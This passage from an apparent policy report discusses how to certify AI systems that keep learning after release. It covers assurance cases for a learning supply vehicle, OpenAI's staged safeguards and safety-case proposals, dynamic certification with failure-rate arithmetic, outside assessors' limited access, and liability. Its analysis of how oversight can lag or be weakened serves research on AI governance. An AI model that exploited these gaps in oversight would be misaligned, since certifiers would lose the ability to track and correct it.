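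| The vehicle still reaches its destination on time | Arrival records from the past month | A rise in late arrivals or long detours |

A conventional case might contain only the first and third claims; this one adds the second and fourth because the vehicle learns. The Department of Defense recommends building the argument around how a system adapts and how testers evaluate its learning. The last row would probably reveal the vehicle's habit of avoiding brown surfaces, which an engineer could then add to the case as a defeater.

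Zheng and colleagues propose something similar for the contracts between a system's components. They want engineers to treat the contracts as versioned documents that change along with the model, its training data, its operating conditions and the evidence from use. They list certification over a system's whole life among the open research problems.

A developer who can revise the claims along with the system may weaken a claim instead of fixing the system. If the vehicle starts arriving late, for example, relaxing the claim about arrival times is much easier than correcting the vehicle. The developer should be free to add evidence but should need someone else's agreement to weaken a claim.

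The department warns that assurance cases take a lot of time and can become hard to manage, and that there is no easy way to calculate how much confidence a whole case deserves. If a case needs 20 claims to hold, and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is about 82%.

### OpenAI's safeguards from training to release

Developers of large language models mostly decide for themselves when a model is ready. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and describes safeguards for each. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. Once staff are using a model, the company tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After release, OpenAI also has to guard against misuse by the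 public.

The stages depend on who is using a model. A model that learned from its users would stay in the external deployment stage however much it changed after OpenAI released it, so its stage would not show when it needed testing again.

In its rules for training, OpenAI has come closer to approving a learning process. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Because the model changes throughout such a run, describing one version would not be enough, and developers would have to justify letting the model keep learning. The company would like this documentation to become full safety cases, as in aviation or nuclear power, but calls this an "aspirational north star".

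OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also allows risk assessment at any point in a model's life and counts monitoring after release among its sources. But it says only that assessment "may" take place after release, which commits the company to very little. A developer whose models learned from users would need a firmer rule, such as a new review after a fixed number of updates or whenever behaviour on a standard set of questions changes by more than a stated amount.

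### Dynamic certification

*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes a more flexible arrangement than the all-or-nothing permission assumed so far, because nobody can fully specify in advance the environment an autonomous system will work in. The certifier approves particular combinations of use and context, then revises the list as evidence arrives.

For the supply vehicle, the first certificate might allow cargo runs on dry roads by day. After 300 drives in light rain without a failure, the certifier could say with 95% confidence that the vehicle fails on fewer than 1% of such drives, and allow it to carry cargo in rain. Carrying soldiers might require a limit of 0.1%, which would take 3,000 drives without a failure. If the vehicle began to get stuck on brown roads, the certifier could withdraw permission for those roads and leave the rest of the certificate in place.

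This works well for a vehicle whose software stays fixed. A vehicle that learns, with 20 drives and five updates a day, will have changed 750 times by the time it completes the 3,000 drives. Before combining the results of those drives, the certifier would still need a limit on how much the vehicle can change or a guarantee about its update rule, and dynamic certification provides neither.

Widening permission safely is also easier than narrowing it in time. Suppose an update raises the failure rate in rain from 0.1% to 1% per drive. The vehicle would still have a 37% chance of completing its next 100 drives in rain, five days' worth, without a failure. If it did, the certificate would be wrong for those five days and nobody would have a reason to change it. The certifier would do better to narrow the permission after any unusually large update and restore it once the new version has passed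 its tests.

All this costs more than a single approval because the certifier needs staff, data links and simulators for as long as the system is in service. The Department of Defense lists similar expenses for post-acceptance testing, along with disruption to operations and data security concerns. The cost would be easier to justify for a thousand identical vehicles than for ten that each learn separately.

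Certifiers also need to see inside the system, but companies may not let them. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the access was much narrower than chief executive Sam Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

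These assessors do not certify systems, and they can presumably learn a good deal from the tools and models they can access. But a certifier that had to revise a permission every week would depend on the company even more than they do. It would need the current weights, the update rule, the latest data and a record of recent failures, and the company could delay an unwelcome decision by sending them late.

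It may also be unclear who is responsible when a certified system causes harm. Suppose the vehicle injures someone after 750 updates. Its designers wrote the update rule, the army chose the roads it learned from, and the certifier allowed it to operate there. Under the AI Act, a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. That rule works when the company deliberately retrains the system. But if a recruitment tool gradually changes as it learns from an employer's unusual applicants, the employer may not know that it has modified anything.

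A certificate could name in advance the person who must suspend a permission when failures increase. It could also require the vehicle to record which software version was running and what it had recently learned. Investigators could then at least tell whether the fault lay in the original design, a particular update or a decision to leave the vehicle on the road.
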